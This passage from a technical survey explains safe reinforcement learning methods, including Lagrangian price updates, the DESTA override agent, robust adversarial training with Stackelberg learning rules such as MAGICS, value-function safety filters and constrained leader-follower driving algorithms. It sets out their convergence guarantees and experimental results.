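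*CSPO* (2026) says the drawback of PID prices is that engineers must tune extra settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, with the ordinary and PID prices as special cases. The controller reduced oscillation in the paper's experiments, which were all run in simulation.

**Regularisation.** The designer changes the game so that its saddle attracts the players. The policy receives a bonus of τ times its entropy, a measure of how random it is, and a penalty of τλ²/2 discourages the price player from setting high prices. These changes move the saddle slightly, so with τ = 0.01 the robot goes fast with probability 0.51, just above the cap of 0.5. Tightening the cap to 0.49 brings the probability back to exactly 0.5. Ding and colleagues use the same trick to prove that the final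 policy has no violation once training has run long enough.

The attraction to the new saddle is also weak. At η = 0.1 the players still spiral away from it. At η = 0.01 they spiral in, but take about 3,500 steps to halve their distance from it. Greater accuracy requires a smaller τ and therefore smaller steps, so the convergence guaranteed for regularised methods tends to be slow.

The **augmented Lagrangian** method subtracts a penalty of (β/2)(C(π) − d)² from the Lagrangian, and removes the penalty when the policy is comfortably within the cap. The best policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier λ. For the robot it is p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/β, provided this value lies between 0 and 1 and either λ is positive or p is above the cap. With β = 10 and λ starting at zero, the update that Lu and colleagues use gives p = 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on, halving the error each round. However, each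 of these policies exceeds the cap, and the algorithm must solve a new maximisation problem almost completely in every round.

### How strong the guarantees have become

These methods now have last-iterate guarantees for finite problems. The results for zero-sum Markov games don't directly apply, because the price player chooses one number for the whole problem instead of an action in each state. Ding and colleagues explain that the best constrained policy can also depend on where runs start, so solving a separate small game in each state can't find it.

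*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent result. Its method regularises both players, first trains the policy at the initial price, and then alternates one policy update with one small price update. Because the price changes slowly, so does the policy's best response, and a single policy update is enough to keep up with it. The table compares how much more work each method needs to halve its error, ignoring logarithmic factors, and includes an earlier regularised method from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024).

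| Method | Work to halve the error | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | 64 times as much | Every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | A fixed number of extra steps | Runs can start in any state; the number of steps may be enormous |
| Regularised, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | About 1,000 times as much | Runs have a fixed length |
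| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 64 times as much | Runs can start in any state |
| Regularised, Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | About 11 times as much | The first policy is nearly optimal for the first price |

Requiring that runs can start in any state is awkward for safety, because some of a car's training runs would have to begin an instant before a crash. The October method avoids this condition, and its own condition is easy to meet with a short warm-up. Its main theorems still assume finitely many states and exact knowledge of each policy's return and cost. An extension covers policies built from a fixed list of features, provided those features describe the values very accurately, but neither the theorems nor the extension covers general neural networks.

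### Tests of price methods

The early tests supported optimism over damping. In a 2023 experiment by Ding and colleagues on a small problem, the final policy of an ordinary price method broke the limit. A PID price removed the oscillation but earned far less reward than the best method. Their optimistic method met the limit with the highest reward of the four, and their regularised method came close. In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues tested five simulated control tasks that make ordinary methods oscillate, including the walker. Their optimistic method, ReLOAD, scored higher on all five than a PID price and a fixed near-optimal price, where the score was the reward minus a penalty for violations. The walker learned to move forward on its knees. Their proof does not cover the neural networks used in these tasks.

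More recent tests show a smaller advantage for methods with proven guarantees for their final policies. On the robot-control tasks of the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as older, heavily engineered methods that lack such guarantees. The October method converged without oscillating and was the fastest of six last-iterate methods on two grid problems with 21 and 25 states, but it has not yet been tested on large control tasks.

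The price set by the price player tends to jump between zero and the maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smoother price rule, which kept mean cost within the cap in all six test settings.

Limits that apply in every state make the problem harder, because each state then needs its own price. A neural network usually supplies these prices, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that this worsens the oscillation, partly because the network generalises from dangerous states to safe ones nearby and sets their prices too high. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise the prices.

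### A safety agent that can take over

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, divide the work differently. A task agent pursues the reward, and a safety agent watches what it is about to do and can substitute an action of its own. Let aₜ be the action that the system actually carries out at step t, and let Iₜ be 1 if the safety agent overrides and 0 otherwise. The two objectives are

task agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

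safety agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( −c(sₜ, aₜ) − k·Iₜ ) ].

The safety agent receives a fixed penalty k for each override. Without this penalty, it would lose nothing by controlling the system all the time. The game is not zero-sum, since an action can be good or bad for both agents.

At each step, both agents propose an action. The safety agent overrides the task agent when its own action would reduce the expected future cost by at least the fee, so the fee sets how much risk the system tolerates. In one test, an accident had a cost of 100 and the fee was 5. Ignoring discounting, the safety agent should then override when doing so lowers the chance of an accident by at least 5 percentage points.

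Mguni and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this comparison converges to the safety agent's best possible value. They also prove that a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to the same value with probability 1. With linear function approximation, the error in the limit is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the approximation allows, a factor of about 7 when γ = 0.99.

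These theorems have two important limits. First, they take the task agent's policy as given, so they do not show that two agents learning together reach an equilibrium. Second, they assume that the states form a stationary, ergodic process, whose long-run averages do not depend on chance. This excludes a car that can be permanently wrecked, as does the assumption behind Zhang's rate for zero-sum Markov games.

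The experiments also used a different algorithm from the one in the theorems. Learning the values and the override rule together was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues used a standard policy gradient method to train a third policy that only decides whether to override.

In DESTA's first test, the agent had to cross a network of one-way routes. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, each step lost 5, and each stop in an unsafe zone carried a 50% chance of a 100-point penalty. The best safe route earned 70. DESTA found it faster than all six comparison methods, two of them price methods, which tended to take the shorter route through the unsafe zone. In a simulated Moon landing, where a violation meant drifting too far sideways, DESTA had the lowest safety cost both during and after training. It also had the lowest safety cost in a grid world with hidden dangers and unreliable rewards. These are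 small problems, with five training runs per method in the first two, so the results show that the idea can work but are weak evidence about real robots. The filter that Oh and colleagues tested on a simulated four-legged robot is a more recent, related design that also overrides a task controller.

### Violations, tuning and reuse

A price method aims for a stated cap, whereas DESTA has no cap in either agent's objective. Under a price method, if training converges, the robot that may go fast half the time does so exactly half the time. Under DESTA with a fee below 1, the safety agent would override every choice of Fast, which is safe but earns no reward. With a fee above 1, it would never override, and a task agent that always went fast would incur twice the permitted cost. No fee reliably produces the half-and-half policy, because the safety agent's decisions are all-or-nothing. DESTA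 is therefore better suited to preventing accidents that should never happen than to keeping an allowed cost within a limit.

The price on violations usually starts low and rises only after the policy has exceeded the cap, so the method relies on violations to set the price. A safety agent can step in as soon as it recognises a danger, which may explain the low safety costs during training in the landing test. But DESTA starts without knowing which states are unsafe and must also learn this from violations, so neither design guarantees safe training.

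Both approaches need tuning. Price methods need suitable step sizes and, for PID prices, several extra settings, but the cap is in units a designer understands. DESTA needs a fee, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 in the experiments, and the designer has to work out what level of violations each fee will produce.

DESTA's clearest advantage is that its safety agent can work with an existing task policy, whereas changing the cap in a price method generally means training the policy again. In the route problem, Mguni and colleagues added a safety agent to a standard shortest-path algorithm and to a policy trained only for reward, and both then reached the goal safely. The convergence theorems also fit this case best, because an existing policy does not change while the safety agent learns. But the safety agent's estimates depend on what that policy will do next, so an engineer who later replaces the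 task policy has to train the safety agent again.

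## Training a controller against a worst-case disturbance

A robot trained with a penalty on violations or with a safety agent is still unprepared for conditions that never arise in training. For example, a robot that learned to walk on a dry floor may fall on a wet one. The Isaacs equation describes the ideal controller for the worst disturbance, but grid methods can solve it only for small systems. For larger systems, researchers train two neural networks against each other, one to control the robot and the other to disturb it.

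### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds on the observation that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force acts on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. Nobody can list every such error in advance, but a controller that withstands all forces up to a certain size should also cope with errors that have the same effect.

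Let x be the parameters of the controller's policy, y those of the disturbance's policy, and J(x, y) the controller's expected return under both policies. The controller maximises J and the disturbance minimises it, so they play a zero-sum Markov game. The controller trains for some number of updates while the disturbance's policy is fixed, then the disturbance trains while the controller's policy is fixed, and the cycle repeats.

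The disturbance doesn't need the same abilities as the controller. Pinto and colleagues let it apply forces to chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. Some of the attacks it learned were subtle. When a cart balancing an upright pole was moving fast, the disturbance pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more and risked leaving its track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

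The 2017 experiments covered five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs each. Even when tested without a disturbance, the best controller trained this way earned 7% more reward than the best ordinary one on Half Cheetah, a running robot, and 8% more on the walker. On the other three tasks, the two were equal or nearly equal. The advantage was clearer when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, because these changes made the ordinary controllers perform much worse.

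However, these tests measured reward, and the game contains no safety limit. The disturbance that minimises reward is the one that slows the robot most, which may not be the one that makes it fall. To train for safety, the designer has to replace the return with a safety value function, as some later methods do.

Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large disturbance forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong disturbance can always prevent the controller from doing its task. They did not prove that the alternation converges. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that a proof is hard to get because, with neural networks, J is usually neither concave in x nor convex in y, and finding an equilibrium of such a game can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

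### Why the controller leads

In many zero-sum games, it makes no difference who moves first. It can when the players' policies are neural networks, so the designer has to choose an order. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the controller the leader and the disturbance the follower, because in deployment an engineer fixes the controller's policy before it faces disturbances. If the disturbance moved first, the controller could prepare for that one disturbance. For example, a robot could lean left against a wind known to come from that side.

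In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the controller commits to a policy first. If the disturbance has exactly one best response to each policy, the controller's return is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its policy from that Nash equilibrium.

The ordinary gradient does not account for this order. It measures how J changes with x when y is held fixed, although y will change in response to x. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) was an early study of learning rules that account for this response.

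Suppose for simplicity that x and y are single numbers, and write J_x, J_y, J_xy and J_yy for the partial derivatives of J. Let r(x) be the follower's best response to x. The follower can't improve on it by a small change, so

J_y(x, r(x)) = 0.

This equation holds for every x in some neighbourhood, so its derivative with respect to x is also zero:

J_xy + J_yy · r′(x) = 0, which gives r′(x) = −J_xy / J_yy.

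The implicit function theorem guarantees that r exists and has a derivative near any such point where J_yy is not zero. The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative,

dJ/dx = J_x + r′(x) · J_y = J_x − (J_xy / J_yy) · J_y.

The extra term accounts for the follower's reaction. In a zero-sum game, it disappears once the follower reaches its best response, because J_y is zero there. It matters before then, and also in games that are not zero-sum.

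When the follower is a neural network, J_yy has one row and one column for each of the network's parameters. For a network with 10,000 parameters, the matrix has 100 million entries, and the leader has to solve a system of equations with it at every update.

### A faster follower

A cheaper rule keeps the ordinary gradients and lets the follower learn faster than the leader. The following game shows how it works:

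J(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2.

If y stays at 0, then J = x², and the leader gains by moving away from 0 in either direction. The origin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best response to x is y = −2x, and

J(x, −2x) = x² − 4x² + 2x² = −x².

A leader that takes this response into account does best at x = 0, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Now let both players follow their ordinary gradients in continuous time, with the follower τ times as fast:

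dx/dt = 2x + 2y and dy/dt = −τ(2x + y).

The matrix of this system has determinant 2τ, which is always positive, so the players converge to the equilibrium at the origin exactly when the trace, 2 − τ, is negative. This happens when the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader (τ > 2). At τ = 2 the players circle the origin forever. With equal learning rates (τ = 1) the trace is 1, and the players spiral outwards, doubling their distance from the origin about every 1.4 units of time.

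A leader that uses the total derivative doesn't need this speed advantage. Here the total derivative is 2x + 2y − 2(2x + y) = −2x. The y terms cancel, so the leader moves directly toward 0 whatever the follower does.

Training in practice takes discrete steps, so the follower can also be too fast. With a leader step size of 0.1, the players converge for ratios between 2.5 and about 24. Above that, the follower overshoots its best response by more at each step.

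The game above is a rescaled part of an example in Fiez and Ratliff (2020). *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* proves the general result. A point where both players' gradients are zero, and which meets some regularity conditions, attracts nearby players at every ratio above some finite value if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. Earlier work had shown this only in the limit of an infinitely fast follower. Fiez and Ratliff also give a formula for the finite value, but it uses the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which a designer doesn't know before training, so in practice the designer has to tune the ratio.

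A fast follower also protects against false success. Change the game to

J(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

At x = 0 we have J = −y²/2, so y = 0 is the disturbance's worst choice, since any other y would hurt the controller more. Yet with equal learning rates (τ = 1), training converges to the origin, because the trace is now τ − 2, which is negative. The records of such a run would look excellent because both networks have settled and the controller copes with the disturbance, but the disturbance is as harmless as it could be. Once τ exceeds 2, training moves away from the origin, and Fiez and Ratliff prove that some finite ratio has the same effect for every such false equilibrium that meets their conditions.

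### A disturbance that leaves the task solvable

Neither rule helps if the disturbance is so strong that no controller can succeed. Huang and colleagues therefore change what the disturbance wants. In their method, RRL-Stack, it maximises

α · (−controller's return) + (1 − α) · (best possible return under this disturbance).

A third network, called the oracle, estimates the best possible return by training under the conditions the disturbance creates. Setting α = 1 gives the original zero-sum game. With α = 0.5, the disturbance maximises the controller's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the controller achieved.

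Suppose the controller gets a reward of 60 in a gust, where 100 was possible, and 0 in a hurricane, where 5 was possible. A zero-sum disturbance chooses the hurricane, from which the controller learns almost nothing, whereas a disturbance with α below about 0.61 chooses the gust.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway, where the controller had to merge from a ramp and the disturbance set how aggressively another car accelerated. The zero-sum disturbance soon learned to block the lane before the merging car could enter it, and the controller learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the controller learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane, away from the other car. In tests that varied the other driver's aggressiveness, it received much more reward than the zero-sum controller, and more than one trained with no disturbance.

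That comparison changed the game and the learning rule at the same time. Another test kept α at 0.5 and changed only the rule. Training was steadier with the leader's total derivative than with ordinary gradients or with a rule that gave the disturbance three updates for each of the controller's. This is reasonable evidence that both changes help, although each result comes from five training runs.

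The controller was sensitive to the value of α. In a simulated Moon landing where the engines responded late, values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 made the controller too cautious. A rule that adjusted α automatically did about as well as the best fixed values.

A more basic objection for safety is that when α is below 1, the disturbance is no longer chosen to be the worst case, so even an exact equilibrium of this game gives no definite information about the worst case. A careful robot may still be able to avoid a crash in a hurricane where the best possible return is low. It would be cleaner to keep the zero-sum game and state accurately which disturbances the set contains.

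### The critic as a third player

So far, both players have known J. In practice a critic has to estimate it, and both players then learn from the critic's mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues had already used the leader's total derivative for the two-player game between an actor and its critic. In their one-step example, it eliminated the cycling. Inverting the matrix of second derivatives is unreliable when the matrix is nearly singular, so they add a constant λ to its diagonal. A small λ leaves the correction almost intact, and a very large one brings back the ordinary gradient. With the actor as leader, their algorithms did at least as well as the standard versions in every test. In one balancing task, a single critic update per actor update was enough to beat a standard algorithm that used 80.

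MAGICS, by Wang and colleagues, adds the disturbance. Let w be the critic's parameters and L its average squared prediction error. The three players and their aims are

critic: minimise L(w, x, y),

controller: maximise J(w, x, y),

disturbance: minimise J(w, x, y).

The critic leads, the controller follows and the disturbance moves last. Only the critic uses a total derivative,

dL/dw = L_w + (dx/dw) · L_x + (dy/dw) · L_y,

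where dx/dw and dy/dw describe how the two policies would respond to a change in the critic. These responses come from the same trick as before. Both J_x and J_y are zero at the policies' equilibrium, and differentiating these two conditions with respect to w gives two linear equations for the two unknown responses. The controller and the disturbance use ordinary gradients, with a faster learning rate for the disturbance.

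It isn't obvious that the critic should lead. Zheng and colleagues found that making the actor the leader always worked better than making the critic the leader. They explain, plausibly, that the critic is well suited to following because its squared error makes its best response comparatively easy to approximate. Wang and colleagues justify having the critic lead by comparing it to the judge of a contest between the other two, but they did not test the other order.

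In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1 under four main conditions. Training must start close enough to the equilibrium, and the ratio of the disturbance's learning rate to the controller's must exceed some finite value. The critic's steps must shrink faster than those of the other two players, and the errors in the sampled gradients must average to zero. Because the critic's steps shrink faster, they can treat the critic as almost constant and apply Fiez and Ratliff's result to the other two players. They then show that a single ratio works for all critics in a small region. They extend the result in a second theorem to a version called MAGICS-Safety, in which J comes from a discounted form of the Isaacs equation instead of a reward.

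The extra computation depends on the underlying algorithm. For A2C, a standard actor-critic method, each of the critic's new gradient steps takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. For SAC, a newer method that also rewards randomness, the exact gradient takes about 10.5 times as much, but approximating the second derivatives reduces this to 1.8 times. Wang and colleagues used this approximation, but its errors do not necessarily average to zero, so the theorem may not cover it.

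### What the MAGICS experiments found

In simulation, Wang and colleagues trained three pairs of controller and disturbance for each task and tested every controller against every disturbance. The baseline used ordinary gradients and equal learning rates. The ablation used the faster disturbance but not the critic's total derivative. On the pendulum task, a controller won if it swung the pendulum upright in time and kept it within 10° of vertical. On Half Cheetah, the score was the total reward for running.

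Each cell in the table gives three results for one controller: against the MAGICS disturbance, the ablation's and the baseline's, in that order.

| Controller | Pendulum wins, A2C (%) | Pendulum wins, SAC (%) | Half Cheetah reward, A2C | Half Cheetah reward, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8 / 67.4 / 74.6 | 66.5 / 63.3 / 80.8 | 972 / 968 / 1,122 | 1,444 / 1,459 / 1,557 |
| Ablation | 36.4 / 40.6 / 38.2 | 51.5 / 57.5 / 83.0 | 316 / 285 / 326 | 1,218 / 1,207 / 1,229 |
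| Baseline | 59.6 / 58.0 / 53.0 | 61.3 / 60.3 / 80.3 | 361 / 336 / 409 | 990 / 1,017 / 1,021 |

The MAGICS controller came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its lead was large with A2C and small with SAC on the pendulum. On Half Cheetah with A2C, it earned about 2.7 times as much reward as the baseline against the MAGICS disturbance. When a push tipped the robot over, the MAGICS controller turned the fall into a roll that put the robot back on its feet, while the baseline controller left it wriggling along on its face.

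In the ablation, the faster disturbance alone made the A2C controller worse than the baseline in all six comparisons, even though this is the rule with a proof for two players. With SAC, it helped on Half Cheetah but mostly hurt on the pendulum. The proof assumes that both players know J, and it evidently doesn't carry over when a critic is learning J at the same time. Most of the benefit seems to come from the critic's total derivative.

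The table also suggests that training did not reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the disturbance plays a best response to the controller. With A2C on the pendulum, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against its own disturbance but only 67.4% against the ablation's. Its own disturbance was therefore not a best response, at least as measured by games lost.

The hardware test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 motorised joints. Wang and colleagues trained a MAGICS-Safety controller and a controller from ISAACS, an earlier adversarial method, for 1.5 million steps each in simulation, with pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged the real robots from various angles. The MAGICS-Safety controller kept the robot upright for the full 25 seconds, despite a peak force above 120 newtons. The ISAACS controller failed under a peak force below 120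 newtons.

This is encouraging, but I would not put much weight on it as a comparison, since no two pulls by hand are the same and the published evidence is little more than one recorded run for each controller. The forces also far exceeded the 50 newtons used in training, so no worst-case guarantee for the training set would have applied to them.

The theorem does not guarantee that either robot is safe, so someone still has to test or verify each trained network. It applies only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium, and a network with random initial weights may well start too far away. The equilibrium is also only local, which means that small changes to the disturbance network can't make it more harmful, but a completely different pattern of pushes might do more harm. And if the robot is too weak to withstand the pushes, training may converge to a controller that lets it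 fall.

Convergence is still a practical problem in newer work. *UACER* (2025) aims to solve, among other problems, the convergence difficulties caused by policies that change at the same time. It trains several critics in parallel and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the zero-sum game of 2017, and notes that a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed when there are finitely many states and actions. Robots with continuous joint angles don't meet that condition.

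### A class of games with a global guarantee

*Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) gives a much stronger result for convex-concave games in which the leader's choice limits what the follower may do. Its main application is a robot that has to reach a target while an opponent tries to catch it. The rules forbid any robot move that the opponent's move would turn into a collision, whereas earlier formulations usually discouraged collisions with a huge negative reward.

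In this game the opponent leads and the robot follows, the reverse of the order in MAGICS. The robot sees the opponent's move before choosing its own, which is easier than committing first, so a good result here supports a weaker safety claim.

Let x now be the leader's choice, y the follower's, f(x, y) the follower's payoff, and g(x, y) ≥ 0 the limit on the follower. The leader wants to minimise

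F(x) = the highest f(x, y) over all y with g(x, y) ≥ 0.

Simultaneous gradient steps can fail even in simple games of this type. Goktas and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop holds x fixed and finds the follower's best allowed choice, together with a Lagrange multiplier for the limit. The outer loop then moves x a small step downhill on F. The multiplier matters because the leader can hurt the follower by lowering its payoff directly or by taking away its options, and the multiplier measures how much losing those options affects the payoff.

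If F is convex, and f and g are concave in y, descent can't get stuck at a point that is only locally optimal. Goktas and colleagues prove that their method then gets within ε of the leader's best result and within δ of the follower's. The number of gradient evaluations needed is proportional to 1/(ε²δ²), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving both errors takes about 16 times as many. This holds from any starting point and with noisy gradients. Without such structure, the problem is NP-hard in general, even if f is convex in x and concave in y and the constraint is linear.

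The guarantee has two limitations for safety. It covers the average of the parameters over the whole run, not the last iterate. δ also bounds how far the final policies may exceed the limit, so the ban on collisions holds only approximately.

The conditions are also restrictive. For the pursuit problem, positions must change linearly with the players' moves, which is not true of a real car because it has to steer. Each player's move must also be a linear function of its own position, so a neural network cannot choose the moves.

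The experiment still used steered cars and neural networks. Goktas and colleagues compared a robot trained for the Stackelberg game with one trained for a generalized Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move version. The table shows how many of 50 games each robot won on average.

| Opponent's training | Stackelberg robot | Nash robot |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the target, Nash | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| Guard the target, Stackelberg | 49.2 | 9.6 |
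| Chase the robot, Stackelberg | 50 | 0 |

The Stackelberg robot also won faster, in 28 steps on average instead of 32, and when it lost it survived longer, for 33 steps instead of 19. These differences are big, but the two robots also learned with different algorithms, one using nested loops and the other simultaneous gradients. A robot that loses all 50 games to a simple pursuer may not have trained properly. The experiment shows that the nested method can work outside the conditions of its theorem, but not whether the equilibrium concept caused the better results.

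### From value function to safety filter

Adversarial training produces a critic as well as a controller, and for safety the critic may be the more useful of the two. If it approximates the safety value function V, it can check the actions of any other controller while the robot is running. This is a safety filter. Let f(s, a, d) be the next state after action a and disturbance d. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* gives the standard rule:

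if the lowest V(f(s, a, d)) over all disturbances d is at least 0, carry out the task controller's action a; otherwise, carry out the safety controller's action.

On a wet road, the car's brakes may deliver as little as 2.5 m/s². The car is 25 m from an obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s, so it needs at most 20 m to stop. The task controller's next action would hold this speed for another second. That would leave only 15 m, so the filter brakes instead. After a second of the weakest braking, the car is 16.25 m away at 7.5 m/s and needs at most 11.25 m to stop. It is still safe, and the filter can check the next action in the same way.

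With the exact V, this argument applies at every step. From any state with V ≥ 0, the safety controller can choose an action that leads to another such state, whatever the disturbance does. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the task controller's actions, and an engineer can replace the task controller without retraining the filter, which was not true of DESTA's safety agent. The value function assumes only that the safety controller can take over at the next step.

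In practice, the critic learns V(f(s, a, d)) as a function of the state, the action and the disturbance, so the filter doesn't need a formula for the robot's motion. The filter uses the trained disturbance network's output as the worst d. If training has reached only a local equilibrium, the network may have missed the most harmful push, in which case V is too high and the filter steps in too late. The quadruped filter of Oh and colleagues starts to act before V gets close to zero, which leaves some room for such errors but doesn't remove them.

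The disturbance set is also difficult to choose. A drone designed for the strongest wind anywhere on its route will fly too cautiously in the calm parts. An engineer could train one value function for each wind strength and switch between them, but as *From Space to Time* (2025) points out, each function assumes that its bound on the wind will hold forever. A filter that relies on the calm-weather function may therefore respond too late when the wind picks up. The paper instead develops a value function that engineers can train in advance and that adapts as the disturbance changes from place to place.

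*LEAP-CBF* (2026) limits the total effort of all pushes instead of the size of each one. Its value function measures the least total effort that a disturbance would need to make the robot fail. If that takes 30 units from the current state and the disturbance has only 20, the robot is safe. This suits disturbances that can be strong for a moment but not for long. The training method also avoids part of the convergence problem by freezing the safety controller for the final estimate. Only the disturbance is still learning at that stage, so the game becomes an ordinary problem with one agent. The estimate then describes the controller that will run, although it is still too optimistic if the disturbance has not found the attack that needs the least effort. The tests included a Unitree Go2, as in the MAGICS experiment.

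Most filters are added to a task controller that was trained without them, which can lead to constant interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proposes training the filter first, against a disturbance, and then training the task controller with the filter in place. The task controller can then learn which actions the filter will reject and plan around them. This seems to me the most sensible division of labour so far, because the reward no longer has to be balanced against a penalty for violations. However, safety then depends entirely on the filter, and so on how well the disturbance was trained.

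## A leader and a follower with separate safety limits

Unlike a disturbance trained only to make the robot fail, the driver in the next lane has a destination and wants to avoid a crash. A car that treats this driver as a worst-case opponent will therefore be far too cautious. The leader-follower model allows for such mixed motives. One car chooses its action first, the other gives its best response, and each has its own reward and safety limit. Zheng and Gu built two learning algorithms on this model in 2024. Both did well in simulated traffic, but the convergence proof needs a condition that removes most of the conflict between the two cars.

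### Two rewards and two caps

Let π₁ be the leader's policy and π₂ the follower's. Each agent i has an expected discounted reward Jᵢ, an expected discounted cost Cᵢ and a cap dᵢ. For a given π₁, the follower's best response π₂* solves

maximise J₂(π₁, π₂) over π₂, subject to C₂(π₁, π₂) ≤ d₂.

The leader anticipates this response and solves

maximise J₁(π₁, π₂*) over π₁, subject to C₁(π₁, π₂*) ≤ d₁.

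The follower's cap can help the leader. Suppose a crash in the merging game no longer affects the rewards but counts 5 units against each car's safety cap, and both caps are zero. A car that goes now earns 10 whatever the other does. A car that yields earns 5 if the other goes and nothing if both yield. If the leader goes, the follower would earn more by going too, but its cap forbids the crash, so it yields and the leader earns 10. Without its cap, the follower would always go, so the leader would have to yield to respect its own cap and would earn only 5.

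Separate caps also leave the leader without responsibility for costs it causes the follower, because the leader's cap counts only its own costs. In one of Zheng and Gu's tests, the follower has to leave a side road before it reaches an obstacle. A leader that blocks the way may force the follower into the obstacle without adding to its own costs. Against such a leader, the follower may have no policy that meets its cap, and then π₂* does not exist.

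### Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning

Zheng and Gu started from Bi-AC, the bi-level actor-critic method that Haifeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their method, constrained Stackelberg Q-learning (CSQ), adds safety limits to Bi-AC's search for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Each car has two neural networks. One estimates Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂), the car's expected discounted reward after both cars act in state s. The other estimates Gᵢ(s, a₁, a₂), the expected discounted cost. Suppose the cars take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, receive rewards rᵢ and costs cᵢ, and arrive in state s′. CSQ then does the following:

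1. For every possible leader action in s′, it finds the follower's reply, which is the action with the highest Q₂ among those with G₂ ≤ d₂.
2. Among the leader actions that keep G₁ ≤ d₁ given that reply, it picks the one with the highest Q₁. Call the resulting pair a₁′ and a₂′.
3. It moves Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a₁′, a₂′), and Gᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) towards cᵢ + γGᵢ(s′, a₁′, a₂′).

For example, if the chosen pair has Q₁ = 10 and G₁ = 0.2, γ is 0.9, and the leader has just received a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, the reward target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the cost target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cars use the same search to choose their actions during training, except when they act randomly to explore. Each car has five actions (left lane, right lane, faster, slower and no change), so the search covers 25 pairs.

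CSQ differs from the two-level problem in two ways. The follower sees only the leader's next action rather than its whole policy, so the leader commits to one step at a time. CSQ also caps the expected future cost from every state, not just from the start of a run, so the search has no solution if some state has no action that meets the cap.

### Continuous actions

Checking every pair of actions becomes impractical when the actions are throttle and steering. If each control had 20 settings, each car would have 400 actions and the search would cover 160,000 pairs. The second algorithm, CS-MADDPG, replaces the search with two policy networks. It adapts MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics take every agent's actions as input during training. The leader's network maps the leader's observation to an action a₁. The follower's network then maps a₁ and the follower's own observation to an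 action a₂.

The leader then adjusts a₁ in the direction

∂Q₁/∂a₁ + (∂a₂/∂a₁) · ∂Q₁/∂a₂ − λ₁ · [ ∂G₁/∂a₁ + (∂a₂/∂a₁) · ∂G₁/∂a₂ ].

The terms with ∂a₂/∂a₁ account for the follower's reaction. If the follower brakes slightly when the leader accelerates slightly, the leader's gradient includes the effect of the extra space. The Lagrange multiplier λ₁ rises while the leader's estimated cost exceeds its cap. The follower has its own multiplier, and its gradient has no reaction terms because no agent moves after it.

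This takes less computation than the implicit gradient used against disturbances, because it measures how the follower's current network reacts to an action and does not account for how retraining would change that reaction. It also replaces CSQ's strict exclusion of actions over the cap with a penalty on safety cost, whose weight can cycle.

In both algorithms, the leader has to send its chosen action to the follower before either car moves. Two cars from one manufacturer might manage this, but a car and a human driver could not. Zheng and Gu also describe versions with several leaders and followers, or with a chain of cars in which each sees the actions of all the cars that choose before it. Their tests involved only two learning cars.

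### Four driving tests

In three of the four simulated tasks, each car earned 2 points for keeping its speed within a set range. The first car to cross the finish line earned 10 points and the second earned 5. A collision had a cost of 5. On the racetrack, the cars drove at constant speed and earned most for staying in the centre of the lane. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two of the methods compared, train several agents under cost limits without a leader.

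| Task | Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | CSQ | Bi-AC | No collisions after convergence, against about 10%; higher and steadier reward |
| Roundabout | CSQ | Bi-AC | Higher reward and fewer collisions |
| Intersection | CS-MADDPG | Bi-AC, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Reward close to MACPO's, slightly safer, faster convergence |
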